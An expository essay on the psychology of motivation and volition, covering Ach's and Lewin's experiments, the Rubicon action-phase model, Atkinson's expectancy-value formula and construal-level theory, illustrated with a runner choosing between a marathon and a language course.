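# Motivation and Volition: How Agents Choose Goals and How They Act on Them

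## What is the difference between choosing a goal and carrying it out?

Psychologists divide goal-directed behaviour into motivation and volition. Motivation is the selection of a goal, in which an agent weighs how desirable and how feasible the options are and chooses one. Volition covers the processes that start, guide and protect action toward the chosen goal. In everyday English, "motivation" often means little more than drive or enthusiasm, but this section uses the narrower meaning found in Achtziger and Gollwitzer's *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action* (2018). They distinguish the two because strong motivation to reach an outcome is not normally enough to bring it about. People often fail to take the necessary steps even when they badly want something and know they could get it.

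Suppose Nora has three free evenings a week. She could use them to learn Portuguese or to train for a marathon in April, but she does not have time for both.

### How a wish becomes a goal

Desirability is the value Nora expects from reaching a goal and from its consequences. On Achtziger and Gollwitzer's account, she would estimate it by asking what the short-term and long-term consequences are, how good or bad they would be for her, and how likely they are. Learning Portuguese would let her talk to her partner's parents. The marathon would make her fitter and might impress her sister, but it might also ruin a knee. Feasibility is her estimate of whether she can reach the goal with her abilities, time and opportunities. To judge it, she would ask whether she can produce the result by her own efforts and whether her situation helps or gets in the way.

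Feasibility and desirability both involve probability. The chance that Nora will finish the marathon is part of feasibility, while the chance that finishing it will impress her sister is part of desirability. She could estimate the first correctly and still be wrong about the second.

Nora also doesn't judge her wishes one at a time. Achtziger and Gollwitzer note that an attractive wish can seem less attractive beside a larger one, and that a wish can seem more feasible alongside others than it does alone. If Nora also hopes to move to Lisbon some day, the marathon seems a little less attractive. If she already means to spend her Sundays cooking with her partner's mother, she can practice Portuguese with almost no extra effort. Many of these questions have no firm answer, and people rarely have time to consider them all, so they usually decide with some still open.

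Suppose Nora picks the marathon. Until then, running it was a wish, which she could drop without breaking a commitment. Now she has a goal intention, a commitment to reach a certain end ("I intend to reach Z"). In *The Goal Concept* (2018), Gollwitzer treats the change from wish to binding goal as the first boundary in a four-phase model of action.

An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, now or later. In October, Nora can intend to run a marathon in April even if she hasn't bought running shoes yet. Philosophers call this pure intending, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates it with someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls people "planning creatures" because they frequently settle in advance on plans for the future. Being settled on something also seems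 different from wanting it most. Nora may have wanted to run the marathon more than she wanted to learn Portuguese all through September and still have been making up her mind.

### What remains to be done after the choice

Volition covers what Nora has to do to carry out her October decision, such as going for a run on a wet Tuesday. She has to work out when and where to run and recognise a good opportunity when it comes. Once she is training, she has to try harder when it gets difficult and start again after a week of flu. She also still has other goals. A free evening is about equally good for going for a run, phoning a friend or doing her tax return, but she has time for only one of them.

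One tool for carrying out a goal is the implementation intention, an if-then plan that ties a foreseen situation to a response, such as "If I come home from work on a Tuesday, I will put on my running shoes before I sit down." A goal intention specifies only an end, and the if-then plan adds when to start and what to do first.

Gollwitzer warns against assuming that people go through this whole sequence before every act. Many actions resume something the person began earlier, so Nora does not need to compare running with Portuguese again before her twentieth run. A commitment also does not always lead to intense planning, since people mostly start planning when something threatens to disrupt their pursuit of the goal.

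### How each process can fail alone

Suppose Nora has not run a single kilometre by April. There are at least two possible explanations. She may have gone back and forth all winter between the language and the race without settling on either, or she may have chosen the race in October and never started training. Her training log would look the same either way, so we cannot tell which process failed unless we know what she had decided.

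Research on bedtimes is useful here because researchers ask people what they had meant to do. Kroese, Evers and colleagues (2016), in *Bedtime procrastination*, define their subject as going to bed later than intended without external reasons. Of the 2,431 Dutch adults they surveyed, 53.1% said they went to bed later than they would like to on two or more days in an average week. In a follow-up diary, the researchers checked people's reasons for going to bed late, counting a crying baby as an external reason but not an interesting television programme. Ewert, Winkler and Tomczyk (2026), in *Sleepless in Germany*, describe people who scroll, stream or linger long past their intended bedtime. The questionnaire they translated into German includes the item "I want to go to bed on time but I just do not," which describes a failure of volition.

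The Dutch percentage probably overstates how often this happens, because it counts people who go to bed later than they would *like to*, and many of them have never resolved to go to bed earlier. *Why we postpone sleep* (Suh, 2026) reports a closer measure from a diary study by Kok and colleagues, in which residential college students went to bed later than they had *intended* on 54% of nights.

People miss an intended bedtime for different reasons. The students' most common reason was losing track of time (32.6%), followed by wanting time to themselves (20%). Suh draws on earlier interviews to distinguish mindless delay from deliberate delay, in which people stay up on purpose to regain some freedom at the end of the day, and from strategic delay, in which someone with insomnia, for example, waits until sleep is likely to come. A person who resolves to be asleep by eleven and looks up from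 the phone at half past twelve still has the same goal but hasn't carried it out, so only volition has failed. A person who decides at eleven that a free hour is worth more than the sleep has made a new choice, perhaps a poor one, and acted on it efficiently. The person with insomnia who waits up is still pursuing sleep, but in an unusual way.

Motivation can fail even when volition works perfectly, but people notice this less because it looks like success. If Nora chose the marathon mainly to make friends, she might train for five months without missing a session, finish the race, and realise that she had run nearly every kilometre alone. Achtziger and Gollwitzer note that people often discover they overrated a goal only when they look back on what they achieved and see that they had overestimated some consequences or overlooked others.

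### Three uses of the word "volition"

Merriam-Webster's *Volition* defines the word in everyday use as the act or power of making one's choices or decisions. Someone who leaves a job "of her own volition" chose to leave it. Here, choosing belongs to motivation instead, so the everyday meaning is almost the reverse of the one used in this report. Specialists also disagree about what the word means, and three of their uses matter for what follows.

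In the psychology of action, volition is the regulation of goal pursuit. It can last for months and includes planning, waiting, starting and restarting. Nora's whole winter of training counts as volition.

Many philosophers use "volition" to mean something much briefer, a mental occurrence that starts and guides a movement while the movement is going on. Ginet (2005) gives a strict version in *Volition*, where a volition is a mental action by which a person exerts force with the body, and its content is limited to the immediate present. The person wills that this very act of willing should make a certain part of the body push with roughly a certain force and direction. Nora can decide all at once to run another lap, but she cannot will all at once the whole series of pushes that make up the lap. Ginet compares volition to steering with a wheel, as opposed to pressing a button that sets off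 a ready-made turn. Volitions of this kind "do not plan at all", whereas planning is a large part of volition in the psychologists' sense.

*Against Unconscious Volition* (Bayne, 2024) allows volitions to have broader content, such as pouring a cup of tea, but still distinguishes them from intentions. An intention can persist while a person is thinking of nothing in particular, as Nora's does while she sleeps, whereas a volition exists only while it is actively shaping thought and behaviour. Other philosophers have used the word for a kind of desire or an unconscious process, and Ginet reports one view on which intention, trying and feedback together fill the role of volition, so no separate volition is needed.

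Neuroscientists tend to describe volition as a capacity. *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition* (Haggard, 2019) defines it as the capacity for endogenous action, meaning action that comes from within the agent, and especially for goal-directed endogenous action. Humans share this capacity with some other animals. A reflex, by contrast, is an immediate response to one identifiable stimulus. "From within" is imprecise, because a sudden pain in the abdomen also comes from inside the body, and doubling up over it is hardly volitional. Haggard's example of voting is better, because a vote depends on many outside facts, including the party's manifesto and the candidate's record, but no single fact triggers it.

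This capacity spans both motivation and volition. Haggard counts choosing whether to act, and which action to perform, as part of what makes an action volitional, but those choices may belong to the selection of a goal. Haggard also discusses only bodily movement, which excludes keeping one's mind on a list of irregular verbs, although a psychologist of action would call that volition.

From here on, "volition" without further comment means the regulation of goal pursuit. Findings about momentary acts of will, or about self-generated movement, still bear on it, but they are findings about parts of it or about something that overlaps with it. (The "second-order volitions" of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt are a different thing again: wants about which of one's own wants should lead to action.)

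### Four kinds of awareness

Writers who ask whether volition is conscious can have quite different things in mind, and at least four of them need separate names.

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. For example, the burning in Nora's calves at the eighth kilometre feels a certain way to her.

Being aware of a goal means knowing what one is trying to achieve. If a neighbour asks Nora why she is out in the rain, she can answer that she is training for a marathon. But Achtziger and Gollwitzer hold that the mental representation of a goal can guide a person's actions without the person being aware of it.

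Agentive awareness is the sense of being the one who is acting and of what one is doing. Nora rarely attends to her stride, but she would notice at once if her leg began to kick on its own. Bayne describes this sense as staying in the background, since someone who picks up a glass mostly attends to the glass. Ginet contrasts trying an unfamiliar dance step, which draws attention to the leg, with strolling on a fine day, which does not, but insists that even the inattentive walker has some sense of making the movements happen. When a tap below the kneecap moves the leg, the person has no such sense. Haggard adds that a sleepwalker is unaware of walking, while a person who sneezes is aware of the sneeze and of not having chosen to start it.

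People can have agentive awareness of an action they disapprove of. In anarchic hand syndrome, which follows certain kinds of brain damage, one of the patient's hands makes purposeful movements that the patient does not want, such as lifting a cup of tea they know is too hot to drink. Patients complain that the hand has a mind of its own. Bayne contrasts them with someone who has sworn off sugar but reaches for a doughnut at an office party. This person experiences the reaching as their own doing, which is why it is embarrassing.

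Reflective self-awareness is the capacity to think about and assess one's own goals, desires or actions. Nora, for example, uses it when she wonders after a run whether her wish to finish a marathon is just vanity. She could have run the whole route without asking herself this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of action, describes a range of cases that runs from the purposeful movements of a spider, through several steps, to the autonomous acts of self-consciously active human beings. Reflective self-awareness appears only late in that range.

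### The two main questions

One dispute is over whether motivation and volition are distinct processes. Each seems able to fail without the other, which is some evidence that they are, but a sceptic can explain the late night with the phone differently. Perhaps at half past eleven scrolling was more attractive than sleep, and the person did what was most attractive, just as people do when they choose a goal. On that view there is only one process, weighing options, which continues after a goal is chosen. To answer the sceptic, one would have to find something in the pursuit of goals that more weighing cannot explain, such as a change in how people think once they have decided, or a way of helping them act without changing how desirable or feasible the goal is.

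The other dispute is over whether volition needs self-awareness, and the answer depends largely on which kind of self-awareness is meant. Bayne argues that volitions are essentially conscious. Alfred Mele and David Rosenthal allow them to be either conscious or unconscious, and Peter Carruthers defends something close to the view that they are always unconscious. They disagree about whether there is something it is like to have the momentary states that start and guide behaviour. Even if Nora had such states on every run of the winter, and all of them were conscious, it would remain an open question whether she must also be able to examine her goal in order to keep pursuing it.

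## Where did the distinction come from?

The German psychologist Narziss Ach began measuring volition experimentally in the early 1900s. In a 1905 book, he wrote that the problem of the will has two sides, how an intention forms (motivation) and what it then does (volition), and that he would study only the second. Jutta Heckhausen's *The Motivation-Volition Divide and Its Resolution in Action-Phase Models of Developmental Regulation* (2007) opens its history of the subject with that passage.

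### Ach's experiment

When Ach published *On Volition* (1910), one school of psychology explained the flow of thought entirely by association. Ach pointed out that 80–90% of educated adults who hear the word "mother" think at once of "father", because they have so often met the two ideas together. But when asked for a rhyme, they think of "brother", because the intention to rhyme overrides the stronger association. Ach called this after-effect of an intention a "determining tendency" and looked for a way to measure its strength.

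Ach wanted to set an intention against a habit and find out how much habit the intention could overcome. He created new habits from nonsense syllables, such as "lim" and "fab", so that he could control their strength by the number of repetitions. Everyday habits were unsuitable because nobody knows how many times a person has heard "mother" and "father" together. He presented the method to a congress in April 1906, according to the preface of *Über den Willensakt und das Temperament* ("On the Act of Will and Temperament"; Ach, 1910).

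In the first phase, participants read series of syllables aloud from a moving drum. Ach spread out the practice because spaced repetitions form stronger associations. To give three series twenty readings each, for example, he had participants read all three ten times, then all three six times, then all three four times. In some series, every second syllable rhymed with the one before it ("zup tup mar par"), and in others it was the previous syllable spelled backwards ("dus sud rol lor"). To create very strong habits, he had participants repeat the same series over several days, for example up to 150 times.

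In the second phase, participants saw a single syllable and, depending on the instruction, formed a rhyme, swapped the first and last letters, or said the first syllable that came to mind. A chronoscope timed each response to a thousandth of a second. Ach did not tell participants what the experiment was for, and he remarked that trained psychologists made poor subjects.

Suppose a participant has practised "dus sud" and now has to find a rhyme for "dus". Out of habit, the participant is inclined to say "sud", which doesn't rhyme. Such responses could take two or three times as long as saying whatever came to mind, for example 2,500 milliseconds instead of 800. When the practised syllable did rhyme, habit and intention led to the same answer, and rhyming tended to be quicker than saying whatever came to mind. With enough practice, people who were trying hard to rhyme said the practised syllable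 even when it didn't rhyme.

Ach measured the will by the number of repetitions at which the habit starts to override the intention, and called this number the "associative equivalent". For one participant, who was rhyming with moderate concentration, it was between 100 and 120. Beyond that, the participant always answered wrongly except when concentrating as hard as possible. Ach thought he could use this measure to compare different people's willpower. He also proposed a "law of specific determination", according to which the more specific an intention is, the faster and more reliably people carry it out. He made an exception for inventive thinking, because an inventor can't specify in advance a means that nobody has found yet.

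The University of Konstanz's *The work of Narziss Ach* describes the method as a forerunner of modern conflict tasks such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The method also suits the study of volition in particular because the experimenter chooses the goal, so Ach's participants did not have to decide whether rhyming was worth doing. But some may have cared more than others about following the instruction, and Ach had no separate measure of that.

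### Lewin's objection

Kurt Lewin, a younger psychologist in Berlin, rejected both the measure and the theory behind it. Lewin (1928) summarised the evidence in a lecture to psychotherapists, *Die Entwicklung der experimentellen Willenspsychologie und die Psychotherapie* ("The Development of the Experimental Psychology of Will and Psychotherapy"). In his own experiments of 1922, a habit based on a single repetition sometimes seemed to defeat a strong intention, while 300 repetitions sometimes caused no delay. In a later study from Albert Michotte's laboratory, participants practised linking groups of syllables to sequences of movements 700 times over several weeks. When the experimenter then asked them to say the syllables backwards, they all did so without difficulty. Another researcher, Bouman, found that the associative equivalents of psychiatric patients with markedly weak wills were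 no lower than other people's, which is hard to explain if Ach's number measures willpower.

Lewin used the example of a door handle. People have pressed handles down thousands of times, but they can easily lift one if asked. Even if the lock is rebuilt so that lifting the handle opens it, they make no mistakes when told simply to open the door. But if they are asked to fetch a glass of water from the next room, they may well press the handle down. Lewin concluded that this kind of habit has no force of its own. The drive comes from the larger action, fetching the water, and people make the familiar movement as part of it. If so, Ach had not been measuring the will against an opposing force.

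Lewin had given his own account of what drives an intended action in a 1926 article, "Vorsatz, Wille und Bedürfnis" ("Intention, Will and Need"). Gollwitzer and Liu explain in *Wiederaufnahme* ("Resumption") that Ach believed an intention links an occasion to an action, so that the occasion sets off the action. Lewin thought that forming an intention creates a "quasi-need", a state of tension that works much like hunger and drives the person to relieve it whether or not the planned occasion arrives. Suppose Nora, the runner from the previous section, means to buy running shoes at a shop near her office. If the shop is closed, a quasi-need will make her look for another one. If her sister gives her a pair first, she will walk past the shop without thinking of buying shoes.

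A quasi-need gets its strength from the real needs it serves, and opposing needs weaken it. Lewin therefore expected the vividness of a resolution to have little effect. He reported that intense experiences of willing often go with weak effects, and that people who accept an instruction quite passively can develop a strong quasi-need.

Maria Ovsiankina, who worked with Lewin, tested the idea in 1928. She gave 28 participants tasks such as modelling in plasticine, solving riddles and untangling yarn, and interrupted them partway through. Sometimes she did this by spilling a box of nails and asking for help. After these apparent accidents, participants always went back to the unfinished task. When she interrupted them with a new task instead, they went back 78% of the time. When people resumed, they did so in under twenty seconds 86% of the time, which makes boredom an unlikely explanation.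 Telling them not to resume didn't lower the rate, but it made them furtive. Participants who found the tasks trivial or beneath them resumed less often, as Lewin's theory predicts.

Gollwitzer and Liu point out that Ovsiankina reported no significance tests and too few details to calculate them later. They also argue that Ach's theory predicts that people will not resume an interrupted task, since a half-finished task is not the occasion they had in mind when forming the intention. This seems a little unfair to Ach, who could have replied that agreeing to do a task includes agreeing to finish it.

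### Did Lewin separate motivation and volition, or merge them?

Later authors disagree about Lewin's place in this history. Achtziger and Gollwitzer cite Lewin's 1926 article and a 1935 book by Ach, and credit both men with the view that volition is the form of motivation involved in striving for existing goals. In Heckhausen's account, by contrast, Ach separated motivation from volition, and Lewin tried to reunite them by explaining the phenomena of will through his theory of needs. On her reading, Lewin thought that an intention's effectiveness ultimately depends on how attractive the goal is to the person.

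Lewin's 1928 lecture, which draws on the 1926 article, mostly supports Heckhausen. Lewin told the psychotherapists that researchers must stop treating "the will" as a single thing alongside intellect, drive and memory. He said the word covers many things, including decision, self-control, concentration and perseverance. Experimenters could study these only as part of a general inquiry into psychological forces. He also doubted that an act of deciding has to come before action, since people may discover from their own behaviour that they have already made up their minds.

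The case for the other reading comes mainly from a later text. In *Action Phases and Mind-Sets*, Gollwitzer cites a 1944 chapter in which Lewin and three colleagues distinguished "goal setting" from "goal striving". Lewin used the expected value of the options to explain which goals people set, and his theory of tension to explain how they strive for them. In that theory, the pull of a goal depends on its value and on how far away it seems.

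Lewin could consistently hold both views, because asking what makes Nora choose the marathon is different from asking what gets her out of the door in January, even if needs provide the force in both cases. So it is fair to credit him with separating the two questions, at least by 1944, but misleading to credit him with a separate power of volition in 1926, when he was arguing against one. According to Gollwitzer and Liu's summary of the 1926 article, though, he did allow that some people are better than others at shielding a quasi-need from rival needs, an ability close to what psychologists later meant by volition.

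### How volition disappeared and returned

Psychologists then lost interest in volition for about half a century. Heckhausen attributes this to Lewin's criticism, which weakened the subject in Europe, and to behaviourism, which left little place for the will in the United States. It probably didn't help that Ach published in German, and the University of Konstanz notes that even German researchers hardly know his books.

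Psychologists continued to study motivation, but mostly focused on choice. John Atkinson proposed an influential formula for predicting which tasks people choose. According to Gollwitzer, Atkinson recognised in 1957 that choosing a task and persisting at it were separate problems. He hoped one theory could solve both, in which case whatever made a person choose a task would also determine how hard and how well they worked on it. Experiments sometimes confirmed this but more often did not. Atkinson suggested that people could be too motivated for some tasks and not motivated enough for others, which meant researchers would have to find the ideal level for each task by trial and error.

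In 1977 Eric Klinger pointed out a more basic difficulty with theories based on value and expected success. People often try harder when they meet an obstacle, but these theories predict that they should try less hard, because an obstacle makes success less likely.

Julius Kuhl revived the old distinction in 1983. He separated "choice motivation", which selects a goal, from "control motivation", which carries it out, and complained that psychologists had many theories of the first and hardly any of the second. Atkinson and David Birch had already argued that many competing tendencies act on a person at once and constantly change in strength. Kuhl inferred that the reasons for choosing a goal can't be enough to keep someone pursuing it, because a rival tendency will eventually become stronger. He concluded that people must shield their chosen goal from its rivals, and went on to study why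 some do this better than others. According to Achtziger and Gollwitzer, Kuhl also separated research on volition from the philosophical debate about free will.

### The Rubicon model

Kuhl's work prompted Heinz Heckhausen and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Psychological Research in Munich to start a research programme on volition. In 1987 Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer published the Rubicon model of action phases, which places motivation and volition in a sequence. They named it after the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army, committing himself to civil war. The comparison is a little exaggerated, because people in the model can still give up a goal after choosing it.

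The model has four phases:

- In the predecisional phase, a person weighs wishes against one another and chooses one. This is motivation.
- In the preactional phase, the person has a goal but has not yet started, often because another activity or the lack of an opportunity stands in the way. The task now is to plan when, where and how to act. This is volition.
- In the actional phase, the person carries out the plan, tries harder when it becomes difficult and resumes after interruptions. This is also volition.
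- In the postactional phase, the person compares the result with the goal and with the consequences they had hoped for. This is motivation again, because the person is once more judging what the goal is worth.

People aren't always finished with a goal after the last phase. Someone who falls short may lower the standard or try again, and a goal that is neither reached nor dropped can keep coming to mind and interfere with other goals. Achtziger and Gollwitzer describe a 1994 study by Jürgen Beckmann in which people who had done badly on an intelligence test could stop thinking about it only if they expected to take another.

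Two "tendencies" move a person through the earlier phases. The *facit* tendency (Latin for "it makes", and the source of the German word for a conclusion) ends deliberation. As Nora thinks about the marathon and the Portuguese course, she becomes less likely to discover a consequence she hasn't considered, and her tendency to decide grows. She decides when she reaches a level of clarity she set beforehand. That level is higher for important decisions, so she would spend longer choosing a career than a film. It is lower when information takes a lot of effort to obtain or think through. Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Ratajczak found in 1990 that people could also shorten deliberation by planning in detail how they would carry out one of the options.

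The *fiat* tendency ("let it be done") starts the action. Its strength is the product of two quantities:

fiat tendency = volitional strength × suitability of the situation

Volitional strength is how committed the person is to the goal. Suitability is relative, because a good opportunity now counts for less if a better one is coming. When several intentions compete for the same moment, the person acts on the one with the highest fiat tendency.

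Suppose Nora intends to train for the marathon and to finish her tax return. Her volitional strength is 8 for training and 5 for the tax return (these numbers are invented, since the model has no fixed units). On a dry Tuesday evening, the suitability of the situation is 0.7 for running and 0.6 for tax. The fiat tendency is therefore 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 for running and 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 for tax, so she goes for a run.

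The next Tuesday it is pouring and the forecast for Wednesday is good, so the suitability of running falls to 0.3. Her accountant is free to answer questions only that evening, so the suitability of the tax return rises to 0.9. The fiat tendencies are now 2.4 for running and 4.5 for the tax return, and she does her tax return. She is still more committed to the marathon, though an observer who saw only the second evening might think she had changed her mind.

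### What does volition add?

One difficulty with this model is that, in the simplest case, we can predict which intention Nora acts on without the concept of volition. Achtziger and Gollwitzer write that volitional strength is a positive linear function of the motivational tendency, meaning the desirability and feasibility of the goal. In the simplest case, volitional strength is motivation multiplied by a constant. When Nora's two intentions compete, the constant is the same for both, so it cancels out. She will run whenever motivation times suitability is higher for running than for tax.

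The main reply is that volitional strength can rise above this starting level. Achtziger and Gollwitzer treat it as a threshold for how much effort a person will make, and say this threshold can rise when the person meets a difficulty. For Nora to run instead of doing her tax return on the wet evening, her volitional strength for training would have to exceed 15, almost double its starting value. The model doesn't specify how large the increase should be, so it can't predict whether she would go.

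The increase in effort is the opposite of what a theory of motivation alone would predict, since rain makes a good training session less likely and should therefore weaken the motivation to run. But someone who doubts that volition is separate from motivation could answer that extra effort is often a sensible choice. A cyclist pushes harder on a hill because the hill requires it and the top is still worth reaching. Several psychologists have proposed models in which people work out how much effort to make from their ability, the difficulty of the task and the value of success. Gollwitzer insists that the Rubicon model instead describes a spontaneous and unconscious increase, which Ach and his contemporary Hillgruber had reported decades earlier. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to show that effort rises even when the person has not recalculated whether the goal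 is worth it.

In Gollwitzer's version, volitional strength depends on how desirable and feasible the goal seemed *before* the person chose it. If the marathon starts to look dull in January, Nora's commitment still reflects what she thought in October. Gollwitzer also expects her commitment to weaken if she repeatedly ignores good opportunities to train, even if the merits of the race haven't changed. So two people who now find the marathon equally attractive could differ in their commitment because of when they chose it and what they have done since.

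The model therefore combines the two sides of the old dispute. The starting level of commitment depends on what the goal is worth to the person, much as Lewin thought. The extra effort is closer to what Ach described, since his participant could overcome more than 120 repetitions only by concentrating as hard as possible. Lewin's warning about vivid resolutions applies to that effort too, because Nora may try hard at the front door and feel very determined, and still not go out.

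## How does an agent weigh desirability against feasibility?

In the Rubicon model, a person's commitment to a goal starts from how desirable and how feasible the goal seems. Psychologists usually multiply the two. In expectancy-value theory, the pull of a goal is the value of the outcome times the expectancy, which is the person's estimate of the probability of achieving it. If either factor is zero, so is the product. A goal that someone feels certain to miss should therefore have no pull, however valuable the outcome.

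### Atkinson's formula

Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, gave the best-known version of the theory, which predicts how people choose among tasks of different difficulty. It has three variables. The motive is a person's lasting capacity to take satisfaction in achievement. The expectancy is the probability of success as the person sees it, P. The incentive is how attractive it would be to succeed at this particular task. Atkinson called the incentive "a real stickler" to define, and settled the matter with an assumption. People take more pride in a success the harder the task seemed, so he set the incentive at 1 − P. This gives:

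tendency to approach success = motive × P × (1 − P)

For a person whose motive is 1, the results are:

- P = 0.1 (a hard task): 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- P = 0.5 (an even chance): 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- P = 0.9 (an easy task): 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The tendency peaks when P is ½ because P and 1 − P always add up to 1, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Success at an easy task is nearly certain but worth little, while success at a very hard one would bring great pride but is unlikely.

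People also differ in how much they dread failing. Atkinson assumed that failure is most embarrassing on easy tasks, so he gave it a value of −P and multiplied that by the chance of failing, 1 − P. The result is the same curve upside down. Adding the two curves gives (motive to succeed − motive to avoid failure) × P × (1 − P). Someone whose fear of failure is stronger than their wish to succeed would rather avoid every task, especially one with an even chance of success. If they have to choose, they should pick a task so easy that they can hardly fail or one so hard that failing is no disgrace. When the two motives are equally strong, the formula gives zero for every task, so it can't predict which one the person will choose.

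The formula also predicts what happens after a setback. If a task looks easy at first (P = 0.8), the tendency is 0.16. After a failure the person might lower P to 0.7, which raises the tendency to 0.21. Further drops in P keep raising it until P reaches 0.5. This partly answers Klinger's complaint, from the previous section, that theories of this kind can't explain why people try harder when they meet an obstacle. Atkinson's theory can explain this, but only for tasks that looked easy at first. If P starts below 0.5, the first failure should weaken the tendency.

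### How well the prediction has fared

Atkinson reported several early experiments that broadly fit the model. In one, David McClelland had five-year-olds throw rings at a peg from any distance they liked. Children with a strong achievement motive more often threw from a moderate distance, while the others more often stood right next to the peg or so far away that they had almost no chance. In another, Atkinson offered female college students cash prizes and varied the odds by telling them how many rivals and prizes there were. These students could not choose their task. In that situation, the model predicts that everyone will try hardest at even odds, because people who fear failure can avoid it only by succeeding. Both the more and the less achievement-minded students did better at intermediate odds than at the extremes.

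But the students with a strong achievement motive performed best when their chances were about one in three, rather than the one in two that the formula predicts. The achievement-minded children also preferred odds of about one in three. Atkinson suggested that a strong motive makes people overrate their chances, so that one in three feels like an even bet. He had some separate evidence for this, since people with stronger achievement motives also predicted higher scores for themselves on unfamiliar tasks. But the suggestion makes the formula harder to refute, because a peak at almost any odds below one half will fit it unless the experimenter also measures what each person believed their chances were. Atkinson also didn't measure fear of failure directly in these experiments, but inferred it from low scores for achievement motive. So the evidence supports a preference for moderate risk among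 some people, but it is much weaker on whether that preference peaks at even odds and on why other people avoid moderate risk.

Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2015), in *Motivation and Actions, Psychology of*, note that attempts to predict behaviour from people's motives commonly fail when people consciously reflect on what to do. People may choose a ring-toss distance by feel, but when choosing a career they are likely to think about what it would bring and whether they could manage it.

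### Expected utility

Economists' standard theory of rational choice, expected utility theory, also multiplies probability by value, but the value of an outcome normally does not depend on how hard it was to get. If success is worth 10 and failure 0, success probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give expected utilities of 1, 5 and 9. Expected utility rises in proportion to the probability of success, so a person should always take the easiest route to a given prize.

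Which theory describes someone better depends on what they want. A person who needs €500 for the rent should prefer the way most likely to get it, but a chess player who wants a satisfying evening will not look for the weakest opponent, even though that would give them the best chance of winning.

Atkinson and his colleagues also compared the two theories by offering people choices between bets, such as a certain 30 cents or a one-in-six chance of $1.80. Both have an expected value of 30 cents, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would be indifferent. People with a strong achievement motive chose middling odds more often than other people did, even though winning took no skill. Atkinson thought they had carried over a feeling about winning from games where skill matters. Expected utility theory can accommodate this result if an extra cent is worth more to people at some sums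 than at others. But then it would be a coincidence that the same people also preferred middling distances in a shuffleboard game.

A defender of expected utility could instead include pride in the outcome. Finishing a race that seemed hopeless and finishing one that seemed easy would then be different outcomes with different utilities, and Atkinson's formula would be a special case of the theory. This is a reasonable reply, but it means we could no longer work out what an outcome is worth to someone without first knowing how likely they thought it was.

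### What goes into feasibility

Atkinson used a single probability of success, but the feasibility of Nora's goals depends on both her own efforts and her situation, since a well-trained runner can still have flu on race day. Self-efficacy is Albert Bandura's term for the belief that one can do what a goal requires. Gollwitzer and Oettingen report that people with more of it choose more ambitious goals and persist longer. Heinz Heckhausen extended Atkinson's model to include the expectation that success will bring the hoped-for consequences. Some psychologists count this expectation as part of feasibility, but here it belongs to desirability.

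Suppose Nora makes these estimates (the numbers are invented):

| | Marathon | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she keeps up the work | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the work then succeeds | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| **Feasibility** | **0.6** | **0.4** |
| **Desirability** | **6** | **8** |
| **Feasibility × desirability** | **3.6** | **3.2** |

The desirability of the marathon is the sum of the values of its consequences, each multiplied by the probability of that consequence. Being fitter is worth 5 with a probability of 0.9, impressing her sister is worth 5 with a probability of 0.5, and a ruined knee is worth −10 with a probability of 0.1. That makes 4.5 + 2.5 − 1 = 6. For learning Portuguese, talking to her partner's parents is worth 8 with a probability of 0.9, and an easier move to Lisbon is worth 4 with a probability of 0.2, which makes 7.2 + 0.8 = 8.

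Nora would rather speak Portuguese than finish a marathon, but she chooses the marathon because she has dropped two evening classes before and doubts she would stick to a third. Slightly less doubt would reverse her decision. If she put her chance of keeping up the lessons at 0.6 instead of 0.5, Portuguese would score 0.48 × 8 = 3.84, more than the marathon. If both goals appeal equally to her wish to achieve something, Atkinson's formula gives them the same score, because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6.

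The calculation in the table also assumes that falling short is worth nothing, which is rarely true. If Nora trains all winter and drops out at kilometre 30, she will still be fitter, though she may also have ruined her knee. If she learns half the Portuguese she meant to, she can still ask her partner's mother for a recipe. Suppose falling short is worth 2 for the marathon and 3 for Portuguese. The marathon then scores 3.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4, and Portuguese scores 3.2 + 0.6 × 3 = 5. So a goal with valuable partial results can be worth choosing even when full success is unlikely. Later versions of expectancy-value theory, which EBSCO's *Expectancy-value theory* associates with Martin Fishbein and Jacquelynne Eccles, also include the downsides of acting, such as the three evenings a week Nora would give up.

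### Does it matter how far away the goal is?

The calculation assumes that Nora can estimate desirability and feasibility separately, and that each counts as much in one decision as in the next. In 1998 Liberman and Trope challenged the second assumption. They gave students a real choice between academic assignments that differed in interest and difficulty. Students choosing for the distant future gave more weight to interest, while those choosing for the near future gave more weight to difficulty.

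A change in weights like this could reverse Nora's decision even if her estimates stayed the same. The weight has to be an exponent, because multiplying feasibility by a weight would scale both scores equally. Suppose she is deciding about next year and feasibility has half its usual influence, so we take its square root. The marathon now scores 6 × √0.6 ≈ 4.6 and Portuguese 8 × √0.4 ≈ 5.1. She would sign up for the language course a year ahead and regret it the week before it starts, as people often do after agreeing to give a talk.

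In *Temporal Construal*, Trope and Liberman explain the shift by how people picture the future. In their construal-level theory, people represent distant events by a few abstract features that seem essential, and near events in more concrete and incidental detail. For example, someone thinks mostly about why they want to learn a language when the evening class is months away, and more about the bus to the class as it approaches. A simpler explanation is that people know less about the distant future. A student knows what else is due next week but not what will be due next term, so it makes sense to give less weight to a poor estimate of how much time they will have then.

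In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) later tested the idea about abstraction by repeating the first study in Liberman and Trope's paper with 2,941 people. Participants imagined doing everyday activities either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, they chose between a description of how people do it and a description of why. Locking a door, for example, could be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house. Those who imagined next year chose slightly more "why" descriptions, on average about a third of an item more out of 19. The standardised difference was 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original study. When the researchers left out people who had failed a comprehension check, they could no longer rule out an effect of zero.

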